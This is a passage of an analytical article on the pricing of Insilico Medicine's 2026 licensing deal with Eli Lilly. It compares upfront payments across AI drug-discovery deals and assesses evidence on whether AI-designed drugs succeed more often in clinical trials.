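|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asset licences** | | | | | | |
| Sep 2023 | Insilico, Exelixis | Cancer drug ISM3091 | Cleared for Phase 1 | $80m | About $1bn (estimate) | About 8% |
| Jan 2024 | Insilico, Menarini | Breast cancer drug ISM5043 | Preclinical | $12m | Over $500m | 2.4% or less |
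| Jan 2025 | Insilico, Menarini | Cancer drug ISM9682 | Preclinical | $20m | Over $550m | 3.6% or less |
| Jan 2026 | Insilico, Hygtia | Half the rights to brain drug ISM8969 | Cleared for Phase 1 | $10m | $66m | 15% |
| **Existing drugs and research** | | | | | | |
| Jan 2026 | CSPC, AstraZeneca | Obesity drugs and new programs | Phase 1-ready and earlier | $1.2bn | $18.5bn | 6.5% |
| Mar 2026 | Insilico, Lilly | Oral drugs and new programs | Preclinical and earlier | $115m | $2.75bn | 4.2% |
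| **Research collaborations** | | | | | | |
| Dec 2021 | Recursion, Roche | Up to 40 programs | Discovery | $150m | About $12bn | 1.3% |
| Jan 2022 | Exscientia, Sanofi | Up to 15 drug candidates | Discovery | $100m | $5.3bn | 1.9% |
| Nov 2022 | Insilico, Sanofi | Up to six targets | Discovery | $21.5m* | $1.2bn | 1.8% or less |
| May 2023 | XtalPi, Lilly | One drug candidate | Discovery | Not published | $250m | Unknown |
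| Jan 2024 | Isomorphic Labs, Lilly | Several targets | Discovery | $45m | $1.75bn | 2.6% |
| Jan 2024 | Isomorphic Labs, Novartis | Three targets | Discovery | $37.5m | $1.24bn | 3.0% |
| Jun 2025 | CSPC, AstraZeneca | Several targets | Mostly discovery | $110m | $5.33bn | 2.1% |
| Jan 2026 | Nimbus, Lilly | Oral obesity drugs | Discovery | $55m* | $1.3bn | 4.2% or less |
| Jan 2026 | Insilico, Servier | Cancer research | Discovery | $32m* | $888m | 3.6% or less |
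| Jun 2026 | Insilico, SK Biopharmaceuticals | Neuroimmune research | Discovery | $18m* | Over $2.5bn | 0.7% or less |
| Jul 2026 | Insilico, Takeda | AI drug discovery | Discovery | About $60m* | About $600m | 10% or less |
| **Acquisition** | | | | | | |
| Dec 2022 | Nimbus, Takeda | A psoriasis drug | After Phase 2 | $4bn | $6bn | 67% |

The companies announced all of these figures except two headline values, which are calculated from other figures. Recursion said that each of up to 40 programs could bring it more than $300 million, or about $12 billion in total. Exelixis and Insilico never gave a total, but FLCube's *InSilico Medicine Debuts on HKEX in $2.3B IPO* puts the three drugs that Insilico had licensed to international companies by late 2025 at up to $2.1 billion. Subtracting the value of the two Menarini licences leaves about $1 billion for Exelixis.

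Announced deals are a selected sample. Lilly's first software licence from Insilico was not announced, and a seller that receives a small upfront payment can publish only the deal's total value, or report the upfront payment combined with later ones. Undisclosed upfront payments are therefore probably smaller than those in the table.

Sellers also choose which drugs to offer. On the August earnings call, Zhavoronkov said Insilico designs many of its preclinical drugs for licensing but does not want to license out a pain drug with a novel target cheaply.

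Insilico was the seller in half of the deals compared, including all four asset licences, so any difference between licences and research collaborations could partly reflect how Insilico negotiates.

### Insilico's other deals in 2026

Lilly's upfront payment was nearly as large as the upfront and near-term payments from four other partners combined. Servier, SK Biopharmaceuticals, Takeda and Hygtia agreed to pay Insilico up to about $120 million in total. Some of that money depends on later events. The $60 million from Takeda, for example, covers "project initiation fees, near-term payments and milestones", according to Insilico Medicine. The four deals have a combined headline value of about $4.05 billion, roughly one and a half times that of the Lilly deal.

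SK Biopharmaceuticals, a South Korean company that sells an epilepsy drug, signed a deal with a headline value about 9% lower than Lilly's, but the opening payment is at most $18 million, less than a sixth of Lilly's. The royalty rates are in the single digits, while Insilico says most of its deals carry rates from the high single digits to the mid-teens. SK is much smaller than Lilly and received no finished molecules.

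The $18 million is not far below the $24 million to $29 million that Lilly seems to have paid for research, judging by Insilico's accounts. The existing drugs that Lilly licensed therefore probably account for most of the difference between the two deals' upfront payments.

Hygtia Therapeutics, a Chinese start-up that the drug maker Fosun Pharma helped set up in August 2025, licensed ISM8969 from Insilico Medicine in January 2026. The drug is a pill meant to reduce inflammation in the brain. Insilico was to receive $10 million within 30 days of the agreement taking effect, and up to $56 million in milestones. The upfront payment is the smallest of any Insilico deal in the table, but at 15% it is the largest share of a deal's potential total.

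Insilico kept half the worldwide rights to ISM8969. If half cost $10 million upfront, the whole drug might have cost about $20 million upfront, the same as the second Menarini drug. Insilico also still does some of the development work on ISM8969, whereas Lilly runs the development of the drugs it licensed. In June 2026, Insilico gave ISM8969 to the first human volunteers, in Australia.

### Why did Exelixis pay $80 million for one drug?

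Before the Lilly deal, Insilico's largest upfront payment came from Exelixis, an American cancer drug company. In September 2023 Exelixis licensed ISM3091, which blocks USP1, a protein that helps cells repair their DNA. Tumours with mutations in the BRCA genes already repair DNA poorly, so blocking USP1 may kill them. The licence also covers Insilico's other compounds against USP1, according to Wilson Sonsini.

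The drug was slightly further along than those in the Lilly deal. Exelixis (2023) reported that American regulators had cleared it for human trials in April 2023, so the buyer no longer faced the risk that it would fail the safety studies that precede a trial. Based on the average success rates used earlier, removing that risk raises a drug's chance of approval from 4.7% to 6.7%.

Competition probably raised the price as well. Zhavoronkov told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that "at least five" companies had wanted the drug.

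The Italian drug maker Menarini paid far less upfront for the two cancer drugs it licensed through its American subsidiary Stemline. It paid $12 million for ISM5043 and $20 million for ISM9682. Insilico thus received between $12 million and $80 million upfront for single cancer drugs from the same AI platform within about 16 months. Upfront payments evidently depend heavily on the target, the stage and the number of bidders.

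If about $86 million of Lilly's upfront payment was for existing drugs, Lilly paid slightly more for all of them than Exelixis paid for one. If there were two drugs, the average would be $43 million, about half what Exelixis paid and more than twice what Menarini paid for either of its drugs.

### Does the 4.2% come from combining two ordinary deals?

Upfront payments made up 6.0% of the combined value of the seven earlier drug agreements that Insilico totalled in its annual results, or $130.3 million out of $2,174.8 million. The agreement with Exelixis accounts for most of the upfront money, and without it the share would be about 4.4%.

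Five research collaborations in the table have an upfront payment that excludes later payments. Their upfront shares range from 1.3% to 3.0%, with a median of 2.1%.

Suppose Lilly licensed the existing drugs at an upfront share of 6.0% and bought the research at 2.1%. For the overall share to be 4.2%, the existing drugs must account for about 54% of the headline value:

| | Headline value | Upfront share | Upfront payment |
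|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs | $1,480m | 6.0% | $89m |
| Research | $1,270m | 2.1% | $27m |
| Total | $2,750m | 4.2% | About $115m |

This split closely matches the one inferred from Insilico's accounts, although the two estimates use different evidence. The accounts-based estimate is about $86 million to $91 million for existing drugs and the rest for research.

The match is partly luck, because it depends on using 2.1% for research. At 3.0%, the existing drugs would account for only about $66 million of the upfront payment, and at 1.3%, about $102 million. Still, the 4.2% doesn't need an unusual explanation.

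### What has Lilly paid other AI companies?

In May 2023 Lilly hired XtalPi, a Chinese company that combines AI with physics simulations and laboratory robots, to design a drug against one undisclosed target. XtalPi could receive up to $250 million in upfront and milestone payments, but neither company disclosed how much of that was upfront.

Lilly's agreement with Isomorphic Labs is a more useful comparison. Isomorphic is a sister company of Google DeepMind and builds on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. In January 2024, Lilly agreed to pay it $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestones to find small-molecule drugs against several targets. On the same day, Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $37.5 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in milestones for work on three targets. The upfront payments were similar shares of the deals' maximum value, 2.6% for Lilly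 and 3.0% for Novartis.

Lilly's total upfront payment to Insilico was about two and a half times its payment to Isomorphic. But Lilly probably paid Isomorphic more for research alone, $45 million compared with an estimated $24 million to $29 million for Insilico. Lilly has not published the number of targets in either deal, so Isomorphic may have agreed to work on more of them.

In January 2026 Lilly also signed a research agreement on oral obesity drugs with Nimbus Therapeutics, a Boston company that relies heavily on computational design. Nimbus could receive up to $1.3 billion, including $55 million in upfront and near-term payments. The $55 million is also 4.2% of the total, but because it includes near-term payments, Nimbus's upfront share is lower than Insilico's.

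Lilly's November 2025 agreement with Insilico also covered only research, whereas the much larger agreement four months later included molecules that Insilico had already made and tested.

### Do buyers pay more for assets than for platforms?

Buyers have paid large sums upfront for access to AI platforms. Roche paid Recursion $150 million, AstraZeneca paid CSPC $110 million and Sanofi paid Exscientia $100 million. All three payments were larger than the one Exelixis made for ISM3091.

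These payments cover many programs, though. Dividing each by the maximum number of programs or targets gives a rough price for each:

| Deal | Upfront payment per program or drug |
|---|---|
| Insilico and Sanofi | At most $3.6m |
| Recursion and Roche | $3.8m |
| Exscientia and Sanofi | $6.7m |
| Isomorphic and Novartis | $12.5m |
| Insilico and Menarini, ISM5043 | $12m |
| Insilico and Menarini, ISM9682 | $20m |
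| Insilico and Exelixis, ISM3091 | $80m |

The first four rows are research collaborations and the last three are licences for existing drugs. The cheapest drug cost about as much as the most expensive research program, and the other drugs cost more. The price per program rises if a collaboration produces fewer programs than the maximum. For example, Roche's $150 million would come to $15 million per program if Recursion delivered ten.

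A finished molecule should cost more, since the seller has already paid for the search and shown that it can succeed. In the earlier valuation, a program that still had to find its molecule was worth 43% of one that started with a candidate. The gap in upfront payments is generally wider than that, perhaps because a research partner can also charge for its work during the project. Novartis, for example, agreed to cover some of Isomorphic's research costs on top of the upfront payment.

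Zhavoronkov argues that selling platforms is a poor business. On the August call, he said that drug companies spend little on software for early research and that AI models go out of date within weeks, while "assets are forever". Insilico Medicine plans to make licensing out drugs its main business.

He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the company's revenue supports him on software. Subscriptions and related services brought in $2.7 million in the first half of 2026, only 2.5% of the total. The 2025 figures don't support him on research collaborations. FLCube's *Insilico Medicine Reports $56.2M Revenue in 2025 Amid Strategic Pipeline Buildout* lists $25.0 million from drug discovery work that year, slightly more than the $23.9 million from drugs that Insilico had licensed out or was developing with partners. In 2024, drug discovery work brought in only $3.1 million, compared with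 $76.6 million from those drugs.

Asset licences therefore bring in larger sums, but irregularly. Research fees are steadier and have been growing.

### Nimbus's $4 billion drug

Takeda's purchase of a psoriasis drug from Nimbus shows how much terms change once a computationally designed molecule has good trial results. The drug, now called zasocitinib, blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in immune signalling. Nimbus designed it using Schrödinger software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind to proteins. This approach is older than Insilico's generative AI, but companies now often combine the two.

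In December 2022, after the drug had done well in a Phase 2 trial, Takeda agreed to buy the Nimbus subsidiary that owned it. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront, 67% of the potential total, and agreed to pay another $1 billion if annual sales reach $4 billion and a further $1 billion if they reach $5 billion. There were no milestones for Phase 3 or approval, so Takeda took on the remaining risk of clinical failure.

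The $4 billion is about 35 times what Lilly paid Insilico. Average success rates and the shorter wait explain much of the gap:

- A drug that has passed Phase 2 has about a 50% chance of approval, against 4.7% for a preclinical candidate. That makes it nearly 11 times as likely to reach the market.
- In the earlier worked example, Phase 3 starts five years after signing. Receiving the same income five years sooner makes it worth 1.6 times as much at a 10% discount rate.

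Together these make the later drug about 17 times as valuable, even if both would sell equally well. Takeda also avoided the cost of the early trials. The rest of the gap could reflect the drug's unusually good results, the size of the psoriasis market and competition among buyers.

Dividing $4 billion by 17 suggests that the same drug would have been worth roughly $230 million before human trials, minus the cost of the trials. A buyer would probably have offered less, because nobody would have known then how well the drug would work.

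Nimbus was also the seller in a 2026 agreement with Lilly, this time for research on drugs that did not yet exist, and accepted an opening payment of no more than 4.2% of the total. How much a buyer will pay upfront seems to depend much more on trial results than on which company designed the drug or how. Zhavoronkov similarly said on the August call that drug companies avoid new targets early on but "are willing to pay a lot of money" after a successful Phase 2 trial.

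### What happened after the early deals?

None of Insilico's licensed drugs has come close to earning its full headline value, and the oldest licence is only three years old.

Exelixis bought ISM3091 for $80 million and now calls it XL309. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Exelixis (2026) described more than half a dozen trials of zanzalintinib, an experimental cancer drug that it hopes to launch next, but did not mention XL309. XL309 is evidently not among the programs that Exelixis most wants investors to notice, but companies often leave early-stage drugs out of such announcements, so the omission does not show that Exelixis has stopped work on it. Insilico still included the drug in its August pipeline table.

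Both Menarini drugs have reached human trials. Insilico Medicine's *SABCS 2026* (2026) announced that preliminary Phase 1 results for ISM5043, which Menarini calls MEN2312, would be presented at a breast cancer conference in San Antonio in December. These are the first trial results for a drug that Insilico has licensed to a large foreign partner. A decision to start Phase 2 could trigger another payment if the contract provides for one.

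Insilico has earned about $25 million of a possible $550 million, or 4.5%, from the other drug, ISM9682. It received $20 million upfront and, about a year later, a $5 million milestone payment for the first patient.

That $5 million is about 0.9% of the milestones in the ISM9682 contract. The same percentage of Lilly's $2.635 billion would be about $25 million, the amount the worked example assumed for the start of Phase 1. If Lilly's milestones cover several drugs, the $25 million would be spread across them, with perhaps $5 million due as each one enters trials.

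TaiGen Biotechnology, a Taiwanese company, reached its first milestone sooner. In December 2025 it licensed from Insilico the Greater China rights to ISM4808, an anaemia drug that regulators had cleared for human trials in 2023, according to Insilico Medicine (2025). TaiGen dosed the first volunteer by March 2026, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported receiving a milestone payment that month. The whole contract is worth less than $100 million, so the payment was presumably small.

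Insilico's licensed drugs earned at most about $27 million in milestones in 2024 and 2025 combined. They brought in $100.5 million over those two years, of which $73.3 million came from upfront payments, and the remainder may include payment for other work. That remainder equals about 1.3% of the $2.04 billion in milestones on the seven earlier drugs. This is a reasonable result for drugs at such an early stage, since payments due in the first two and a half years of the worked example make up less than 3% of the total, even if every trial goes ahead.

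Older deals by other AI companies have had mixed results. Recursion, which uses AI to analyse images of cells, had received at least $210 million from Roche by October 2025, almost four years into their deal. That is less than 2% of the $12 billion headline value. The total includes the upfront payment and two later payments of $30 million each for maps of how brain cells respond when researchers switch off individual genes. Recursion earned the $60 million by delivering these maps, without having to wait for a drug to succeed in trials. If Lilly's contract includes payments for research results, Insilico could also receive some money before any new drug reaches Phase 1.

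Exscientia, a British company that later merged with Recursion, had less success with two early partners. In January 2020 it announced a collaboration with Bayer worth up to €240 million, which the companies ended less than two years later. The same month, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that it had designed with Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma entered human trials. The companies promoted it as the first AI-designed drug to reach that stage, but Sumitomo dropped it after Phase 1.

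## Did Lilly pay more or less because AI designed the drugs?

AI design probably made little or no difference to what Lilly paid. The available prices suggest that Lilly judged each molecule by its target, stage and test results, and cared little about how Insilico had designed it. A modest premium or discount can't be ruled out, because neither company has published the number of drugs in the deal.

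### Three ways to read the price

| Reading | What Lilly would have to believe | What its deals should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | AI-designed drugs succeed more often | It pays more for an AI-designed molecule than for a similar one from elsewhere |
| Discount | The method is unproven | It pays less for a similar molecule, or holds back more until trial results arrive |
| No difference | Only the target, stage and data matter | Similar molecules cost about the same, and prices vary widely within one AI company's portfolio |

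The 4.2% upfront share does not show whether Lilly paid more or less because AI designed the drugs. Suppose a buyer would normally pay $40 million upfront for a certain kind of drug, in a deal worth up to $952 million. It might raise both figures by half if it likes AI, or cut both by half if it distrusts AI, but the upfront share would still be 4.2% either way.

A buyer can also expect to pay more under the same terms if a drug has better odds, because the drug is more likely to reach the milestones that trigger payments. In the earlier rNPV example, the deal had an expected value of about $190 million. Raising the Phase 1 pass rate to 75% increases that to about $225 million, while the upfront payment stays at $115 million and the headline value at $2.75 billion.

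A low upfront share is slight evidence that the buyer doubts the drugs will succeed, because a sceptical buyer is more willing than a confident one to replace upfront cash with milestone payments it expects never to make. But Lilly's upfront share was 4.0% in its deal with Innovent, which neither company presented as an AI deal, so this evidence is weak.

### What Lilly paid InnoCare

A better test is to compare what Lilly paid in similar deals with and without AI. The closest comparison is its September 2026 agreement with InnoCare, worth up to $3.35 billion, for research on up to five targets. The deals are six months apart and both sellers do early research in China, but InnoCare did not mention AI.

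InnoCare licensed no existing drugs to Lilly, so only the research half of the Insilico deal is comparable. Based on Insilico's accounts, Lilly appears to have paid $24 million to $29 million upfront for that half. The companies said it covers "multiple" programs, so Lilly would have paid at most about $14 million per program if there are two, and $5 million to $6 million if there are five. InnoCare could receive up to $20 million per target.

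The apparent discount for AI research may arise because InnoCare's figure includes near-term milestones and Insilico's does not. If half of InnoCare's $100 million is upfront, it receives $10 million upfront per target, and Insilico's price would match that if it were working on two or three programs. The comparison is no evidence that Lilly paid extra for an AI-driven search, and only weak evidence that it paid less.

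The two sellers also differ in ways unrelated to AI. InnoCare already has a drug on the market, so it may have been under less pressure to accept a low offer. The types of drug in its deal are undisclosed and may differ from Insilico's. Insilico may also have accepted less upfront in return for higher royalties than InnoCare's.

### One AI platform, very different prices

Most of Lilly's upfront payment seems to have been for existing drugs, which are best compared with those Insilico licensed earlier. The three cancer drugs that Exelixis and Menarini licensed came from the same software, but the upfront payments for them ranged from $12 million to $80 million. If buyers cared a great deal about the use of AI, these payments would probably have been closer together.

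An AI premium or discount might still apply equally to all three drugs, but if so, it was not large. Their average upfront price was $37 million, somewhat below J.P. Morgan's median of $45 million for preclinical cancer licences. But that median covers only the largest drug companies, which can afford to pay more than Exelixis or Menarini, and three drugs are a tiny sample.

The Lilly deal is harder to judge because we don't know how many existing drugs it included. The roughly $86 million that Lilly appears to have paid for them could support any of the three readings.

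If one of the drugs is a once-weekly GLP-1 pill, as seems likely, it could account for much of the money. Lilly knows how to run obesity trials and would not want a rival to own a convenient weekly pill, whoever designed it. Anyone who saw only the deal's total might then mistake the value of an obesity drug for a premium for AI design.

Selling the drugs and the research together also makes it harder to tell how much Lilly paid for the drugs. Insilico might have offered cheap research to win the licensing deal, or accepted less for the drugs in order to work with Lilly on several new projects. The split in Insilico's accounts might not reveal either.

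### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

Lilly would have a reason to pay a premium if AI-designed drugs were more likely to reach the market. So far they seem to do better in Phase 1 but not clearly better in Phase 2, where most drugs fail.

The newest evidence, the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), came out four days before Lilly and Insilico announced their deal. It compares AI-enabled programs at small drug companies with other programs at companies of the same kind and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programs passed Phase 1, which Roland, a research director at IQVIA, calls a substantial advantage. They did about as well as the others in Phase 2, and too few have finished Phase 3 to judge.

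IQVIA's researchers checked that each program had really used AI, which makes their group of programs more trustworthy than a list based on companies' own claims. The checks also made the group "relatively small", and Roland does not give its size.

Numbers have been published for an older and better-known count, which Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group made in 2024. They went through the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished Phase 1, 21 succeeded, or about 87%, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Only ten had finished Phase 2, and four of those succeeded.

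Luck is a poor explanation for the Phase 1 result. Historical pass rates range from about 40% to 65%. Even at 65%, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes only about once in 75 tries. The Phase 2 result is much less impressive. At Chancellor's industry average pass rate of 28%, ten drugs would produce at least four successes about 30% of the time.

Whether four out of ten is good also depends on the comparison. The Boston Consulting Group considered 40% normal for Phase 2. The data company PitchBook counted the same 40% as an improvement over an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. IQVIA avoided this problem by using similar companies as the comparison, and found no difference.

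Critics have several objections to the Phase 1 figures as well:

- **Many of the targets are well known.** Andreas Bender and colleagues argue that most AI programs work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely in the first place. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites their objection. In an earlier survey, Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, in *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, found that over 60% of the targets AI companies had disclosed were enzymes or belonged to other familiar classes.
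- **The label is loose.** Some of the 75 drugs were vaccines, and some were old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. An old drug that people have already taken safely should find Phase 1 easy.
- **Much of the data comes from the companies.** *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that they may report good news more readily than bad.

Bender's objection matters most for the price. If AI-designed drugs do well in Phase 1 because of their targets, a buyer should pay the same for a drug against the same target whether or not AI designed it. IQVIA's figures can't show whether targets explain the results, since most of the AI-enabled programs it counted also used AI to design a molecule for a known target.

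AI would plausibly help more in Phase 1 than in Phase 2 because Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the results that AI is good at producing well-behaved molecules but has not yet reduced the risk of choosing the wrong target.

On this account, an AI premium would make most sense for a drug like a GLP-1 pill, whose target is proven, so much of the remaining risk is in the molecule. The case is weaker for the research programs, because Lilly says it wants to explore novel mechanisms, and there is no good evidence yet that AI makes those more likely to work.

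The Boston Consulting Group estimated that better Phase 1 results raise a drug's overall chance of reaching the market from 5–10% to 9–18%, assuming ordinary results in Phase 3. That gain can be worth far more than the cost of a Phase 1 study, because a drug that survives Phase 1 gets a chance at approval that it would otherwise have lost. ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, understates this benefit when it objects that the whole gain comes in the cheapest stage, where a study costs about $4 million on average, compared with $13 million for Phase 2 and $20 million or much more for Phase 3. But the benefit depends on the extra survivors being as good as the rest, since the buyer gains nothing by paying for larger trials of drugs that then fail.

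Several well-known AI drugs have disappointed after Phase 1 or been dropped because of new evidence. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists setbacks from 2023 and 2024: Recursion's REC-994 had limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped a cancer program after a competitor's data suggested the approach did not work well. BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after a setback to its lead drug. Failures like these are also common at ordinary drug companies, so they are not evidence that AI makes drugs worse.

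### Rentosertib

Insilico's best clinical evidence comes from rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar and patients lose the ability to breathe. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule, so rentosertib is a harder test of the company's methods than a drug for a proven target would be.

*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The trial compared three dosing schedules with a placebo over 12 weeks, so each group had only 17 or 18 people. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses.

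Average capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group that took the top dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The effect grew with the dose, and patients generally tolerated the drug well.

A gain would be remarkable if confirmed, because most drugs for this disease only slow the decline. Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, said on the August call that Chinese regulators had let the company go straight from Phase 2a to Phase 3 because of these results. But with fewer than 20 people in each group, a few unusual patients can change the average substantially, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

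Insilico began the Phase 3 trial in China in July 2026, according to its interim report. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) puts the planned enrollment at 320 patients. Ren expected the first patient to receive a dose in September 2026 and the main results by 2029. Insilico has made its US application for the oral drug inactive, citing a change in research strategy.

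Lilly signed the deal before rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began and about three years before any results. At most, Lilly could have learned from rentosertib that Insilico had once found a new target, designed a drug for it and obtained promising results in a small trial. That is more than most AI companies could show in March 2026, and it may have helped persuade Lilly to consider a deal. But one drug's early results are little help in predicting whether a different molecule for a different target will work.

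### No failures before human trials

Luck alone would be a poor explanation for Insilico's record of no failures in the safety studies before human trials, which about 30% of candidates traditionally fail. By its August call, Insilico had named 33 candidates and received 13 regulatory clearances to begin human trials. If each clearance were for a separate candidate with the usual risk, the chance of all 13 passing would be about 1%. Two of the clearances were for oral and inhaled forms of the same drug, rentosertib, but this hardly changes the result.

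The record may partly reflect when Insilico names its candidates. It usually tests a molecule for 28 days in at least two animal species first. In crowded fields it sometimes tests up to four species and makes competitors' molecules for comparison. Molecules that fail these tests never become candidates, so Insilico's record leaves out some failures that a company naming candidates earlier would count.

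A buyer might not mind where the failures happened, because thorough testing has already made a molecule worth more by the time Insilico offers it for sale. But the buyer would then be paying for animal data, which any careful company could produce without AI. Zhavoronkov expects some future failures and said the company was "mentally preparing" for them.

### Does a faster search make a drug worth more?

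Insilico reports an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate, compared with 4.5 years by traditional methods, or 2.5 years by the company's lowest estimate. One obesity drug, ISM0676, took 14 months, and chemists made and tested fewer than 200 molecules.

This claim is only about speed. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a review of the field, suggests that faster preclinical work may be the main benefit of AI, since the drugs it examined progressed through trials at rates similar to those of other drugs. IQVIA found that the rest of development slowed in 2025, as trials took longer overall and the gaps between them grew by three months.

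A buyer will pay more for a molecule that is more likely to work. Once a molecule exists, the time it took to find doesn't affect what it can earn, but if the buyer can also search quickly and cheaply, it has less reason to pay someone else for the result.

Suppose a molecule is worth $100 million to a buyer today, before any payment to the seller. The buyer could instead spend $30 million and 4.5 years finding an equally good one itself. At a 10% discount rate, a $100 million molecule that arrives in 4.5 years is worth $65 million now, or $35 million after subtracting the cost of the search. The buyer should therefore pay the seller no more than $65 million, the price at which buying would also leave it with $35 million.

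Now suppose AI cuts the buyer's own search to $10 million and 18 months, or makes drugs succeed 1.5 times as often, or both. (The higher Phase 1 pass rate alone would have an effect of about that size if later trials went as usual.)

| Situation | Value of the seller's molecule | Value of the buyer's own search | Most the buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, ordinary success | $100m | $35m | $65m |
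| Buyer can also search quickly | $100m | $77m | $23m |
| Only the seller's drugs succeed more often | $150m | $35m | $115m |
| Buyer can match the seller on both | $150m | $120m | $30m |

The figures are invented, and the example assumes that every search succeeds. The risk of failure would make a finished molecule more attractive. Still, AI raises the price a seller can charge only if the buyer cannot get the same advantage elsewhere. If everyone's search becomes faster, the price of a preclinical molecule should fall, even if the drugs are better.

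Finding a molecule cheaply also lets the seller accept a lower price. A company that spends $10 million on the search can profit at a price where one that spent $30 million would lose money, and if several such low-cost companies compete for the same buyer, they may have to sell at that price.

### What else could Lilly have done?

Lilly did not depend on Insilico for access to AI drug design. In October 2025 it announced a supercomputer with the chip company Nvidia, which it planned to use to learn from the results of millions of experiments and shorten development, as BioSpace reports. It was also paying Isomorphic Labs, XtalPi and Nimbus to design drugs by computer, and it had licensed Insilico's software since 2023. Zhavoronkov told CNBC that Lilly is ahead of Insilico in some areas of AI, according to The Decoder's *Eli Lilly signs $2.75 billion deal with AI drug developer Insilico Medicine*,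 though he may have been flattering a customer.

This makes it unlikely that Lilly paid a large premium for the search itself, which fits with how little of the upfront payment seems to have been for research. Lilly could not quickly use its own computers to get a molecule that had already been through months of animal tests. Even with a search as fast as Insilico's, starting again would have delayed Lilly by at least a year, which could be expensive in a market as competitive as obesity.

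Insilico's advantage may also be temporary. On the August call, an executive conceded that general AI models from the largest AI laboratories would soon find targets about as well as Insilico's. The executive thought Insilico was still well ahead in chemistry and that rivals would need at least 18 months to catch up, partly because they lacked laboratories in China that could test molecules quickly. If Chinese laboratories account for much of Insilico's speed, some of what looks like an AI advantage is also available to InnoCare and Haisco.

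### How the companies explain the price

Neither company has said that Lilly paid more or less because of AI. Lilly's Andrew Adams called Insilico's technology "a powerful complement" to Lilly's expertise in clinical development. He mentioned speed but did not say he expected the drugs to succeed more often. If Lilly had paid for better odds of success, it might have mentioned them, though a buyer wouldn't normally explain its valuation in a press release.

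Insilico is keener to credit AI. In its interim report, it presents the deal as a sign that large drug companies are growing more confident in its platform. But when Zhavoronkov discussed prices with investors, he talked mostly about the drugs. He said some of Insilico's preclinical drugs are worth more than analysts think "because many of them are actually designed for licensing". The company picks targets that large drug companies already want, then works out which properties a molecule would need for one of them to buy it. By its count, 27 of its 33 candidates are for targets that others are also pursuing, and six are for new ones. This strategy makes sense if buyers pay for the target and the data, as Zhavoronkov evidently believes.

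He also scorned companies that sell access to AI without having produced any drugs. He calls their agreements "Pinocchio deals", after the puppet who is persuaded to bury his gold coins to grow a money tree.

Insilico's explanation also includes competition between buyers. An executive said the company shows a new molecule to many potential buyers, improves it in response to their comments and tries to get them to bid against each other. This usually takes six to nine months. Insilico presented its two GLP-1 pills publicly in early November 2025, less than five months before it announced the Lilly deal. If the deal included either pill, the talks either began before that presentation or went unusually fast. Neither company has said whether anyone else made an offer, so it is unclear how much competition raised the price.

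One of Zhavoronkov's remarks supports the idea that Lilly paid less because AI designed the drugs. "We do not want to license out cheaply anymore," he said in August, explaining that Insilico's track record should now get it better terms. This implies that Insilico had licensed some drugs cheaply before, perhaps because buyers doubted an AI company with little to show. But he did not say which drugs he meant, and small companies that need money often sell cheaply regardless of the technology they use. He also said Insilico would still license some drugs cheaply, but not the ones with the greatest potential.

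Outside sceptics have mostly questioned AI drug discovery in general rather than this price. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, has pointed out that no AI drug has reached the market, as Scientific Computing World reports. Dylan Reid of the investment firm Zetta Venture Partners said in Endpoints News' 2023 article *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* that the stock market had once valued AI platforms in the billions but that a platform was now "probably a drag on valuation". Reid was talking about whole companies, whose shareholders pay for the software and staff as well as the drugs, whereas Lilly could take the molecules it wanted and leave those costs with Insilico.
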